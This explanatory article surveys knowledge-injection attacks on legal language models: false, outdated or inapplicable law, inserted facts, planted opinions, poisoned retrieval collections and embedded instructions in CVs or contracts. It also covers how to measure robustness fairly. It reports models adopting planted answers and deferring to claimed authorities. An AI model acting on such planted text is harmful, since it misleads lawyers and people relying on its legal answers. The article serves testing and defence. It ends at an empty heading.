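# Robustness of legal language models to knowledge-injection attacks

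## What a knowledge-injection attack on a legal model is

A language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what follows the preceding text. Lawyers, courts, companies and people without a lawyer now use such models to research law, review contracts and draft filings. A legal language model is any language model used for this work, whether a general-purpose chatbot or a model with further training on legal text. A knowledge-injection attack places false, misleading or irrelevant statements of law or fact in the model's input to change its answer, without altering the model itself.

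Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, brought the term into legal AI. They took criminal cases and added material that a trained lawyer would disregard, to test whether models reason from legal knowledge or react to particular words.

### Where the text comes from

A model answers a legal question using information stored in its weights during training and information in its context. The weights are the numerical parameters that determine its output, and the context is all the text that arrives with the question.

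In a typical legal product, the context begins with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's question and often a case file of pleadings, contracts, witness statements and letters. Many products also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the context. The model then writes its answer from the whole context. The collection may hold authorities, which are the sources of law an answer can rest on, such as statutes, regulations, treaty articles and precedents. It may also hold commentary, official guidance and superseded versions of any of these documents.

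The US standards institute NIST (2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that such applications assemble the context for each query from outside sources. Someone who can change those sources can therefore influence the output without using the application.

A model receives everything in its context as a single sequence of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model has no inherent way to tell data from instructions; it only predicts the next token, a word or part of one. Models have much the same problem telling an official text from an opponent's account of it. A developer can label each passage with its origin, but the label is also text, and the model may not give it the right weight.

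### The legal syllogism and its three openings

Much legal reasoning has the form of a syllogism, which applies a rule (the major premise) to the facts of the case (the minor premise) to reach a conclusion. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case in the United States against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks how long they have to appeal. The rule is that parties have 60 days when a federal agency is a party to the case. The Department is a federal agency, so the person has 60 days.

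A false statement can affect the rule, the facts or the conclusion in this reasoning. The context might misstate the rule by including an invented amendment that shortens the period, or by presenting the ordinary 30-day rule as the one that governs. It might misstate the facts if a document in the file describes the opponent as a private contractor, in which case the model may apply the law correctly and still get the deadline wrong. Or it might supply a false conclusion, such as a memo reporting that an experienced lawyer has already put the deadline at 30 days. The correct rule and facts are then still in the context, and the model only has to rely on its own inference instead of the reported answer. In this example, the error would make the user hurry unnecessarily. If the opponent were private, the correct deadline would be 30 days, and a wrong answer of 60 days could lose the appeal.

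Hu and colleagues used the same three-part structure of rule, facts and conclusion to test models on Chinese criminal law. The model reads the facts of a case and picks the crime from four options, three of which lawyers easily confuse with the right one. In one case, a factory worker breaks safety rules, and a conveyor belt catches fire, destroying equipment. The right answer is negligently causing a serious accident, and a tempting wrong answer is arson. They attacked the rule by adding the statutory provisions on a wrong crime, with a note that the model could refer to them. They attacked the facts by swapping words for near-synonyms or appending the legal elements of a wrong crime. They attacked the conclusion by reporting that someone, ranging from a schoolchild to a judge, thought the defendant was guilty of the wrong crime, or by mentioning an earlier offence, which they say has no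 bearing on the current charge under Chinese law.

The inserted provisions were genuine. A statute on arson is valid law, and it misleads here only because it does not apply to the case.

Insertions into the facts are the hardest to judge. A model can in principle check a statement about a statute against the statute itself, but it can check an inserted fact only against the rest of the case file. A new fact can also legitimately change the answer, so any test of this kind has to keep the legally relevant facts the same. Hu and colleagues had legal experts annotate the substitute words and elements for this purpose.

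### What it is not

Instruction injection, which security researchers also call indirect prompt injection, places a command to the model inside a document that the model was only meant to analyse. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve the application. Knowledge injection makes a claim instead of giving a command. A model that ignored every embedded command would still be exposed to it, because a legal model's job requires it to take in claims about law and fact.

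Published terminology does not always distinguish knowledge injection from prompt injection. NIST lists poisoning a RAG system's knowledge base as a form of indirect prompt injection because it sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls, and in both cases the attacker controls a resource that the model will read. A vendor's claim that a product resists "prompt injection" therefore may or may not cover false statements of law. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026), a paper on contract review, does separate the two. Nine of its attack templates direct the reviewing model's work, while three only assert something or claim an authority. The two kinds can have similar effects. A statement that a clause falls outside the scope of review contains no command, but a model that treats it as true will skip the clause. The distinction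 still matters for defence because prompt-injection guards, which are separate classifiers, scan a document for commands before the main model reads it.

Hallucination is a different failure, in which the model itself invents the law without needing any bad text. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown year over year. One can tell the two failures apart by asking the model the same question with the suspect text removed. If the model then answers correctly, the text caused the error.

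That comparison is necessary because retrieval does not eliminate hallucination. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight RAG systems on the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code, with no attacker involved. The share of answers containing at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from about 8% for the best combination of system and legal source to 48% for the worst, which used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Such errors can come from the search, the model's writing, or both. A wrong answer from a system under attack is weak evidence that the attack worked unless the tester knows how often the system is wrong without an attack.

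Attacks that alter a model's weights are a separate category. NIST distinguishes training-time attacks, in which someone tampers with training data or distributes a doctored model, from attacks on a model already in use. An altered model carries the fault into every application built on it, whereas injected text works only while it is in the context. "Data poisoning" usually refers to training data, but "corpus poisoning" means adding false documents to the collection that a RAG system searches, which does not change the weights.

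### Who can put text in front of the model

| Source of the text | Where it enters | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing party | Filings, exhibits and letters in the case file | One dispute, but rule, facts and conclusion alike |
| Contract counterparty | The contract under review | One review, or many if the text sits in a standard form |
| Client with a mistaken belief | The question itself | That client's own answer, usually through the rule or the framing of the facts |
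| Someone able to publish into a searched collection | Retrieved passages | Every user whose question brings up the passage, chiefly through the rule |
| Faulty search, no attacker | Retrieved passages | Any question for which the right authority is missing |

An opposing party hardly needs a trick to put contested claims into a legal model's input, because a brief is a one-sided account of law and fact by design. A model that summarises a case file must process such claims on nearly every page. Contract review poses a similar difficulty because, as Heimann and colleagues observe, the untrusted text is the text under review, so a reviewer cannot discard it. They also note that there are few documented cases of anyone planting instructions in real contracts, which is why they measured attacks they had planted themselves.

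Clients do the same thing in good faith. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in multi-turn legal consultations, found that models can adopt a client's legal theory as the premise of their analysis and then use real legal knowledge to support it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) singles out people who represent themselves in court. It considers an answer built on the user's mistaken premise the most worrying outcome and predicts, without measuring it, that this is probably also the most likely one. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) had already measured how models respond to false premises, for instance by asking about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented. Models generally tended to go along with the premise. Llama 2 seemed to resist, but often only by denying that the case or the judge existed. In 2026, Das and colleagues still found high error rates on false-premise questions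 that lawyers had written by hand. Their main benchmark has only 13 such questions out of 317, too few to support a precise rate.

An outsider has the widest reach when publishing into a collection that the model searches. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) examines a system that answers questions about UK building guidance. An attacker who can add documents to such a collection needs no access to the model, its instructions or its operator. Collections of regulations are also assembled from many sources and change by amendment, so a document of doubtful origin that announces a change looks routine. The attacker must still anticipate the question, because a passage that the search never returns has no effect.

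A search can also return the wrong law without an attacker. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, simulated this with CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions in which the model must pick the holding (the ruling on a point of law) for which the opinion cites an earlier case. Demir added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 questions and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. The six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. The lowest rate was 30%, from Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option and writes no prose. But Jev also declined 26% of the questions whose correct holding was present, while each text-generating model declined fewer than 8% of them. The text-generating models were mostly small or low-cost ones running with little or no reasoning, so their results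 should not be assumed to apply to the strongest models. The results do show that a plausible but wrong authority is often enough to mislead a model, even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

Any of the deliberate attackers may know which defence is in place and write text to evade it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and a defence tested only on fixed examples has not been tested against one.

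### Why law is a hard case

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, contrast legal claims with medical ones, which describe a fairly stable biological reality. The truth of a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the rank of the source, and a legislature can make it false overnight. Legal text can therefore be wrong in several ways, each of which needs a different check.

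False law is text that no competent body adopted, such as an invented section or a real section with a changed figure. Readers can detect it by checking an official source, but not by reading the text alone. He notes that a wrong width for an escape stair is stated as confidently and cited as well as the right one.

Inapplicable law is real and in force but does not govern the case. One example is the 30-day appeal rule, which Taranukhin and Shwartz point out would pass checks that it exists and is on topic, and fail only a check of whether it applies to a case against a federal agency. This category also includes law from another country or state, and sources of insufficient rank presented as if they bound the court, such as a dissenting opinion or an agency's list of frequently asked questions. This kind of error is common. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI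 hallucinations, in 933 of which someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

Outdated law was once correct, and whether a version is outdated depends on the date of the facts. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a German tenant who objects by email to a notice of termination. Until the end of 2024, the objection would have failed because the civil code required a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email is enough. Preferring the newest text does not solve the problem. In another case from the paper, a police officer ordered a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful at the time, and the amendment that would have permitted it did not take effect until that August.

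Ordinary retrieval is poorly suited to making these distinctions. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) argues that it ranks passages by similarity of meaning, while legal correctness depends on which norm was in force, on what date and by what official act. A repealed section and its replacement may differ by three words and match a question equally well. Splitting documents into passages also removes context needed to interpret them. For example, one item of the Brazilian constitution, read alone, only names religious bodies and temples. Readers need the article's opening clause and the levels between it and the item to learn who is forbidden to do what to them. De Martim argues that retrieval has changed the typical error from invented citations to real citations that are incomplete or wrong for the date in question. This diagnosis is theoretical and the paper runs no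 benchmark, but the tracker's 933 matters are consistent with it.

An attacker can exploit each of these dependencies with a small edit. Molfetta and colleagues made misleading versions of EU legal texts by changing effective dates, territorial scope, exceptions, or which act overrides another, or by adding tangential material that suggests the wrong reading. None of the edits stated the wrong answer outright, so the model had to reach it by reasoning from the altered text.

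## How to build a fair test and what to measure

In a fair test, the model answers the same legal question twice, once unaltered and once with inserted text. The tester starts with questions that have a known right answer, writes insertions that don't change that answer, and has a lawyer confirm this. Harmless versions of the same questions serve as controls. The tester then varies where the insertion appears and who supposedly said it, and scores each answer given under attack against the model's answer to the unaltered question.

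### Questions and insertions

Each question needs one right answer for a stated jurisdiction and date. Hu and colleagues took case facts from two existing collections of Chinese criminal cases and updated the recorded crimes to match current law. Ten law graduate students listed similar crimes to use as wrong options. Without such close alternatives, the planted answer would be implausible and the test too easy.

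Molfetta and colleagues had a language model write their 1,127 questions on EU law, and a jury of three other models reviewed a sample of 100. This is cheaper than hiring lawyers, but the jury saw the questions with the original legal texts, and an attack test also needs someone to check the altered texts.

The wording of a falsehood matters too. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the small model Minerva-7B, paired each of 25 general-knowledge facts with a matching falsehood asserted in five ways, which gave 125 prompts. The model answered 29 of these incorrectly, but it answered all 20 prompts with true premises correctly. It accepted the falsehood when the question presupposed it and asked about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", but not when the prompt asserted it openly and then asked for the truth. Every fact appeared in every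 wording, so harder facts cannot explain the difference. A legal test can copy this design with a false 30-day appeal period, by stating it openly in one version and asking how long the period is, and in another asking which court to file in within "the 30-day period".

### Controls, position and claimed source

A model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to false law, and each control isolates one of them.

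Inserting a neutral sentence of equal length in the same place shows the effect of extra text alone. When Hu and colleagues added a remark about fine weather to the case facts, the accuracy of their five models changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But that remark is much shorter than a statutory provision, so it is a weak control for their longer insertions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* used longer padding, consisting of scenic descriptions without legal terms, numbers or instructions. Even this padding changed the ranking of the few OpenAI models tested.

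Inserting correct law in the same place as the false law shows whether the model uses inserted text at all. A model that ignored it would resist false law perfectly but would be useless in a RAG system. When Hu and colleagues inserted the provisions on the right crime, accuracy rose by 4 to 16 points for all five models.

Rewording the question without changing its meaning shows how often a model's answers change without an attack. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *CITED BUT NOT CONSULTED*, gave five open models 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated the right to private and family life. Rewording the question altered 14% to 23% of the verdicts, and a planted instruction to find a violation altered 19% to 41%. For one model, Gemma-3-12B, the two figures were 16.7% and 20%, a difference of a single case. A tester without the rewording control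 would have attributed the whole 20% to the attack. The attack's effect is not simply the difference between the two figures, however, because the instruction pushes verdicts in one direction and rewording may push them in either.

A test should vary where the injected text appears, because models do not use all parts of a long prompt equally. Hu and colleagues moved a reported opinion through the prompt sentence by sentence and found the strongest effect at the beginning and end. A test that inserts text only in the middle of a long filing may therefore understate the risk. Hu and colleagues also measured the effect of the claimed source by keeping the opinion the same and changing only the person who held it.

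### Scoring each case against its clean version

Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the insertion, and attacked accuracy is the share it answers correctly with it. The performance drop ratio (PDR) expresses the loss as a share of clean accuracy:

PDR = 1 − (attacked accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

A negative PDR means that the insertion helped, as the true provisions did.

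In an invented example, a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and gets 70 right. With the insertion, it gets 28 of those 70 wrong and 7 of the other 30 right, for a total of 49 right. It gives the same wrong answers as before to the remaining 23. The model chooses the planted answer 12 times without the insertion and 33 times with it.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
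| Clean accuracy | Right without the insertion ÷ all questions | 70/100 = 70% |
| Attacked accuracy | Right with the insertion ÷ all questions | 49/100 = 49% |
| PDR | 1 − attacked accuracy ÷ clean accuracy | 1 − 49/70 = 30% |
| Right answers lost | Right before and wrong after ÷ right before | 28/70 = 40% |
| Verdict change | Answers that differ from the clean answer ÷ all questions | 35/100 = 35% |
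| Planted-answer rate | Answers that match the planted one ÷ all questions | 33/100 = 33%, up from 12% |

PDR is 30% although 35 cases changed, because the 7 gains cancel 7 of the 28 losses. A report should give both the gains and the losses, since a law firm whose clients are among the 28 gets no benefit from the 7. PDR also doesn't show the starting accuracy. A model that falls from 40% to 28% has the same PDR as this one, but with four options, 28% is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

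The share of right answers lost is not offset by wrong answers that become right, but it can rest on very few cases. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this share the attack success rate in *Which Changes Matter?*. In one of their tests on Chinese criminal cases, the system was right on only 3 of 36 cases before the attack and got all three wrong afterwards, so the attack success rate was 100%. The system also got one case right that it had got wrong before the attack, which this rate does not count.

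If the inserted text contains a command, the tester can measure injection compliance, the share of outputs that match what the attacker asked for. This measure overstates the attacker's influence when the model would have given the same answer anyway. Half of the 30 cases that Sadhu and colleagues used were real violations, so a model that never read the planted instruction would still often give the requested answer. Compliance ranged from 73% to 96%, while 19% to 41% of verdicts changed. Llama-3-8B had the highest compliance but the lowest share of changed verdicts.

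Knowledge injection contains no command, so the equivalent measure is the planted-answer rate, which also needs to be compared with the clean answers. Some set-ups need further measures. For altered reference texts, Molfetta and colleagues combine three accuracies into indices. Tests of prompt-injection guards use paired AUC because a guard produces a score instead of a legal answer.

### Blocking the planted answer is not enough

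Many tests of defences count how often the system avoids giving the attacker's answer. Suppose the true deadline for an appeal is 60 days and the planted one is 30. If the defended system answers 90 days, these tests count that as a success, even though a user who relies on it could miss the deadline. They also count it as a success when the system declines to answer, which does less harm but doesn't help the user.

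Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, examined this problem in RAG systems, using general-knowledge questions instead of legal ones. They saved answers to each question under four conditions: clean passages and poisoned passages, both with and without a defence. One defence was an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge.

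In a test of 100 questions with one planted passage each, 60 of Llama-3-8B's answers contained the planted answer without the TrustRAG defence, and 60 contained it with the defence. TrustRAG removed the planted answer from 20 outputs but introduced it into 20 others. Counting only the removals would suggest that it stopped a third of the successful attacks.

Dahal and Xiong then read the 40 changed pairs. Of the 20 removals, 16 were real, but only 6 of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14 introductions, the model mentioned the planted answer while questioning or rejecting it, and the automatic text search had counted the mention as a successful attack. They also had a judge model decide whether each output endorsed the planted answer. By that measure, the attack succeeded 35 times without the defence and 11 times with it. The defence therefore looks either useless or fairly good on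 the same saved outputs, depending on the scoring rule. Text search is likely to do especially badly on legal answers, since a careful answer often names the wrong rule to explain why it does not apply.

Even the fall from 35 to 11 does not show that users got more right answers. On 200 other questions with clean passages, the judge model's verdict on TrustRAG's answer was inconclusive in 147 cases. Dahal and Xiong leave open whether the defence preserves the quality of ordinary answers. To find out, a tester has to sort the outputs from all four conditions into right answers, planted answers, other wrong answers and refusals.

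A test should also vary the amount of planted text. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual gaps between the search scores of the retrieved passages. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of 60 outputs containing the planted answer. With five, the planted passages filled all the retrieved slots, and the detector caught none of 96.

### How many cases, and which results are comparable

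Small tests give imprecise rates. With 30 independent cases and an observed rate of 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or about 18 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. With 100 cases the margin is about 10 points, and with 400 about 5.

Rankings of models are the least reliable results. Sadhu and colleagues measured how often each of six models changed its verdict when the question named a different treaty article, and compared every pair of models on the same 30 cases. Only 2 of the 15 comparisons showed a significant difference at the usual 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

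Pairing each case with its clean version makes better use of a small sample. McNemar's test uses only the cases where the model's answer changed from right to wrong (losses) or from wrong to right (gains). If the insertion had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as the invented example's 28 to 7 would arise by chance about once in 2,000 tests. With only 30 cases and roughly the same proportions, the split would be 8 losses to 2 gains. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in nine tests, so it is weak evidence of any effect.

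A claim of no failures needs the same scrutiny. If a system passes all of 30 attack cases, its true failure rate could still be about 11%. Some methods of calculating uncertainty don't show this. Sadhu and colleagues report an interval of exactly 0% to 0% for one model that never changed its answer in 18 usable cases, because they repeatedly resampled those 18 cases, which can only produce more unchanged answers. A standard interval for a proportion would extend to about 18%.

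Cases that share material also provide less information than the same number of independent cases. The interval in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, 16.7% to 31.3%, is what 125 independent questions would give. Those prompts came from only 25 facts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Dahal and Xiong handled a similar problem by resampling whole groups of questions that shared planted passages. A legal tester with ten questions about one statute should likewise resample them as a group.

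More cases do not help if two tests measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. They discuss jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with harmful requests, but the argument also applies to knowledge injection. Tests often differ in the number of tries they allow. An attack that works on 10% of single tries will work at least once in 20 independent tries about 88% of the time, so a vendor counting single tries and a researcher counting the best of 20 could report 10% and 88% for the same system. The definition of success matters as much. In the invented example, "the attack success rate" could mean the 40% of right answers lost or the 33% of answers that match the planted one.

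### Multiple choice or free text

Multiple-choice questions make scoring exact, because the planted answer is one of the options and nobody has to interpret the output. But models can sometimes find the right answer from the options alone. Molfetta and colleagues removed the question from three sets of legal exam items and showed the models only the four options. Gemini 2.5 Flash still averaged 65% and GPT-OSS 120B 60%, compared with 25% for random guessing. With the question present, they had averaged 87% and 78%. When the researchers instead replaced the right option with a statement that none of the options was correct, the averages fell to 52% and 46%.

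A model that picks whichever option looks right may resist a false statute without understanding the statute or the case. Testers can check for this by showing models only the answer options, then drop any questions the models still solve. They should also shuffle the options, as Hu and colleagues did.

Free-text answers are closer to legal work, as Molfetta and colleagues acknowledge, but they are much harder to mark. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models wrote judgments for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal. They could draw on numerous precedents, while human candidates relied on what they knew. The examining committee found that no model produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right provisions, although it found the models' style and language exceptionally good. A marker swayed by fluent writing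 could easily miss errors caused by a false authority.

For automatic marking, a judge model is more useful for spotting the planted answer than for deciding what the law is. Dahal and Xiong checked their judge model against human labels on 100 outputs, deliberately overrepresenting difficult cases. Where the judge gave a definite answer, it agreed with the humans on 64 of 69 outputs about whether the tested model endorsed the planted answer, but on only 50 of 68 about whether the answer was correct. It was uncertain about correctness in another 30.

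As a compromise, Sadhu and colleagues let the model reason freely but had it end with a verdict in a fixed format. Some outputs never reached a verdict, and the accuracy figures exclude them. Testers should count missing verdicts separately, because otherwise the score won't reflect attacks that stop the model from answering. For most purposes, a fixed-format verdict on every case works well if lawyers also grade a random sample of the full answers without knowing which ones had an insertion.

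### When the insertion changes the right answer

The hardest design problem is that inserting facts or rewriting the law may change the correct answer. The test then marks a model wrong for correctly changing its answer.

Hu and colleagues state that their attacks leave all facts unchanged, but the attacks append the elements of a wrong crime, which can include the defendant's conduct and state of mind. If the original facts describe carelessness and the added text describes intent, the case file contradicts itself, and the more serious crime may be a defensible reading. Expert annotation reduces this risk, but some of the measured drop may still come from reasonable answers. Inserting a reported opinion is cleaner because it adds no fact about the events, although a sentence about what a judge thought could be mistaken for a ruling in the case.

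Whether an added fact matters also depends on the question. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the added fact is that a suspect in a bribery case surrendered, which makes Article 67 of the Chinese criminal code applicable. A model asked to list every applicable article should change its answer, but one asked only to name the offence has no reason to change it based on the surrender alone. Similarly, earlier offences may be irrelevant to the present charge but still affect the sentence.

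When a test uses rewritten law, the correct answer depends on the instructions. The altered text gives the right answer if the model is asked what the supplied document provides, but the official text does if the model is asked what the law is. In the second case, a model that has only the altered text must find the error from memory. Molfetta and colleagues told the models that details in the texts might be incomplete or misleading, so it is fair to expect some doubt. But a model can doubt the text without knowing the original wording, and a lawyer with the same altered page might make the same mistake. A fairer test of judgment would give the model a second source to compare, access to an official database, or the option of saying that the text needs checking.

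Testers should also include edits that ought to change the answer, because a model that ignored every edit would otherwise look perfectly robust. Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of criminal cases and recorded which articles applied before and after each edit. Their simplest formula counts any change of answer as a success, so they also check whether the new answer exactly matches the new set of articles. Sadhu and colleagues selected cases in which the European Court had found a violation of exactly one of two treaty articles, and asked the models about each article. A model that answered both questions correctly would change its verdict every time. The five models changed their verdicts in 21% to 53% of cases.

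The lawyer's check should therefore come before any model is tested. Two lawyers can answer the attacked version independently, under the same instructions as the model and without seeing the expected answer. If both reach the original answer, the case can be used to test robustness. If both reach the same new answer, the case can be used to test whether the model changes its answer when it should. If they disagree, the tester should leave the case out.

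## Testing false statements placed in the prompt

Hu and colleagues built 3,323 of their four-option questions from LEVEN, a collection of Chinese legal documents, and 15,806 from CAIL2018, a dataset for predicting criminal judgments. The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Baichuan2-7B, ChatGLM3-6B, a version of LLaMA3 further trained in Chinese, and Farui, a legal model from Alibaba Cloud. The prompt asked only for the number of an option, so the models answered without written reasoning. With nothing inserted into the prompt, accuracy on LEVEN ranged from 67% for GPT-3.5 to 85% for Farui. The figures below are for LEVEN; Hu and colleagues describe the CAIL2018 results as quite similar.

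### The conveyor-belt fire, attacked at each level

Hu and colleagues break a crime into four elements: the offender, the offender's state of mind, the conduct, and the interest the law protects. In the conveyor-belt case, the right charge is negligently causing a serious accident, and the tempting wrong one is arson. The offender is the factory worker, the conduct is the breach of safety rules, and the protected interest is public safety.

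Each kind of attack came in several versions. In the rule-level attacks, Hu and colleagues either supplied the provisions on a wrong crime or inserted no law and only reworded the question to ask whether the defendant had committed the wrong crime or some other one. In the fact-level attacks, they swapped either ordinary words or words that describe one of the four elements. In the attacks that inserted elements of a wrong crime, they summarised those elements from either the facts of other cases or the statute and put them at the end of the case facts.

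The paper's explanation of the conveyor-belt case is confused. It lists the worker's state of mind as deliberate, although the right charge is a crime of negligence, and it describes arson as causing a fire negligently. It then rules out arson because arson requires neither a breach of safety rules nor a factory worker, but an act can still be arson when it involves facts that arson does not require. The case makes sense if the worker broke the rule knowingly but did not mean to start a fire. The mistake may be only in the English explanation, since the questions come from Chinese cases. Still, the right answer depends on the worker's state of mind, which is one of the elements that the attack on the facts inserts.

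### What each insertion did

The table gives the range of PDR (the share of clean accuracy lost) across the models. The last column leaves out LLaMA3 because it was much easier to mislead than the others.

| Insertion | PDR, all five models | PDR without LLaMA3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | | |
| Provisions on a wrong crime | 2.9% to 30.6% | 2.9% to 11.2% |
| Wrong crime named in the question | 10.7% to 27.0% | 10.7% to 27.0% |
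| **Facts** | | |
| Ordinary words swapped for synonyms | −1.3% to 0.2% | −0.6% to 0.2% |
| Legal words swapped for ordinary synonyms | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Legal words swapped for legal synonyms | 5.4% to 9.7% | 5.4% to 7.2% |
| Elements of a wrong crime, from case facts | 3.0% to 17.5% | 3.0% to 12.4% |
| Elements of a wrong crime, from statute | 11.2% to 36.7% | 11.2% to 31.3% |
| Fine or stormy weather | −1.9% to 0.5% | −0.1% to 0.5% |
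| A dark night suited to murder | 0.4% to 5.3% | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| **Conclusion** | | |
| Earlier offence | 1.6% to 36.4% | 1.6% to 7.6% |
| Schoolchild's opinion | 8.5% to 37.7% | 8.5% to 18.5% |
| Layperson's opinion | 8.9% to 39.6% | 8.9% to 18.2% |
| Law student's opinion | 17.0% to 40.1% | 17.0% to 23.4% |
| Lawyer's opinion | 21.3% to 42.9% | 21.3% to 32.3% |
| Judge's opinion | 19.3% to 44.2% | 19.3% to 34.6% |

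Weather remarks and ordinary synonyms barely changed accuracy. The changes were all within the margin of error, which is about 1.5 percentage points for each accuracy figure with 3,323 questions. Accuracy fell much more when the text pointed towards a particular wrong charge, and the amount of text mattered little. For four of the five models, a few words in the question naming the wrong crime reduced accuracy more than the full provisions on that crime did.

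These figures are net losses of accuracy. Hu and colleagues do not report how often a model switched to the planted charge, so for some of the loss, models may have switched to one of the other two wrong options.

The judge's opinion had the largest effect of any insertion on three of the five models, but the speaker's claimed rank explains only part of that effect. LLaMA3's accuracy fell from 68% to 42% when the opinion was attributed to a schoolchild and to 38% when it was attributed to a judge, so almost all of the drop came from the statement that someone favoured the wrong charge, regardless of who it was. Rank mattered far more for Farui, whose accuracy fell from 85% to 74% with the schoolchild and to 56% with the judge.

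In the paper's list of attacks, the row labelled "judge" contains a sentence about a lawyer, and the row labelled "lawyer" contains one about a judge. The sentences follow the same order as the columns of results, which suggests that the labels in the list are wrong and the results are right. If the experiment also mixed up the labels, Farui's 34.6% loss would belong to the lawyer and its 22.3% loss to the judge. The published code should show whether it did.

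The table may understate how much damage an opinion can do. In the separate position test, an opinion did the most damage at the beginning or end of the prompt, but in the main experiments the opinions came at the end of the case facts, before the answer options.

### How far the paper's conclusions hold

Hu and colleagues conclude that attacks on the conclusion are the most effective. This holds for four of the five models when the strongest attacks at each level are compared. The exception, Baichuan2, lost 31.3% when given the statutory elements of a wrong crime and at most 21.5% when given anyone's opinion. Inserting an earlier offence is also an attack on the conclusion, but only LLaMA3 lost more than 7.6% to it. The comparison between levels is also confounded, because the insertions differed in length and position as well as content. The provisions came after the answer options, the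 elements and opinions came before them, and the reworded question changed the task itself.

The results for inserted elements are the hardest to interpret. All five models lost more accuracy when the statutory elements of a wrong crime were added to the end of the case facts than when the provisions themselves appeared as reference law. Baichuan2 lost 31.3% with the added elements and 6.3% with the provisions. This fits the concern that the models may have read the unlabelled elements as new findings about the defendant, which would make some of the changed answers reasonable.

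Elements summarised from the facts of other cases did less damage than the abstract statutory ones in every model, even though they read more like findings about a defendant. That suggests the models were matching the added text to the definition of a wrong option rather than treating it as findings about the defendant. A tester could distinguish these explanations by labelling the same elements as the definition of another crime in one prompt and leaving them unlabelled in another.

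The attack with an earlier offence relies on the claim that past crimes have no effect on the current judgment under Chinese criminal law, which is too strong as a general statement. Chen and colleagues, who also work with Chinese criminal law, treat "prior unrelated behavior" as irrelevant but list recidivism among the conditions that should change a model's answer. Recidivism mainly affects the sentence, but an earlier conviction can also determine whether the conduct is a crime. A 2013 interpretation of theft law by China's highest court and highest prosecuting body allows courts to halve the minimum value for theft if the defendant has a previous theft conviction. However, such a rule does not determine which of two similar charges fits the same conduct. The assumption is sound for most of these questions, but a lawyer should check it for any charge whose definition or threshold refers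 to the defendant's record.

### Whether legal training helps

Hu and colleagues also conclude that legal models are more robust than general ones, but they tested only one legal model, Farui. It had the highest clean accuracy of the five models and the smallest losses from wrong provisions, a wrong crime named in the question, and legal synonyms. But the judge's opinion lowered its accuracy by 34.6%, more than for Baichuan2, ChatGLM3 or GPT-3.5. Farui then scored below Baichuan2, which still answered 63% of the questions correctly.

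Legal training may make a model better at recognising that a statute does not apply and also more inclined to defer to a judge. Farui's results fit that explanation but cannot confirm it, because Farui also differs from the other models in size, design and general training. A proper test would compare one model before and after legal training.

Dai and Lin (2025), in *JUDICIOUS*, tested three legal and three general Chinese models. They started with 550 case descriptions, 55 real and the rest written by language models, covering 11 charges. They altered each description by adding details about the defendant that should not affect the charge, such as gender, age, sexual orientation, wealth or appearance. This produced 7,150 altered cases. They then compared the charges each model gave with and without the added details, grouping them as correct, more serious than the correct charge, lighter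 or other.

Consistency was measured with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is complete. The general models ChatGLM3 and ChatGLM4 scored between 0.73 and 0.92, depending on the trait. Among the legal models, HanFei scored 0.81 to 0.95 and DISC-LawLLM 0.53 to 0.69. Lawyer-LLaMA scored at least 0.79 on every trait but one. When the added text described the defendant as very attractive, its score fell to 0.04, and the share of cases in which it named the correct charge fell by 57 percentage points.

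Dai and Lin's results comparing legal and general models are mixed. They stress that legal models sometimes did worse than general ones, but the least consistent model was a general one, Llama2-Chinese, at 0.16 to 0.27. Models differed much more within each group than between the groups. The test was milder than Hu and colleagues' test, because a remark about a defendant's income does not suggest any particular wrong charge. Neither experiment gives a buyer reason to treat training on legal text as evidence of robustness.

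### False premises and asserted answers in newer models

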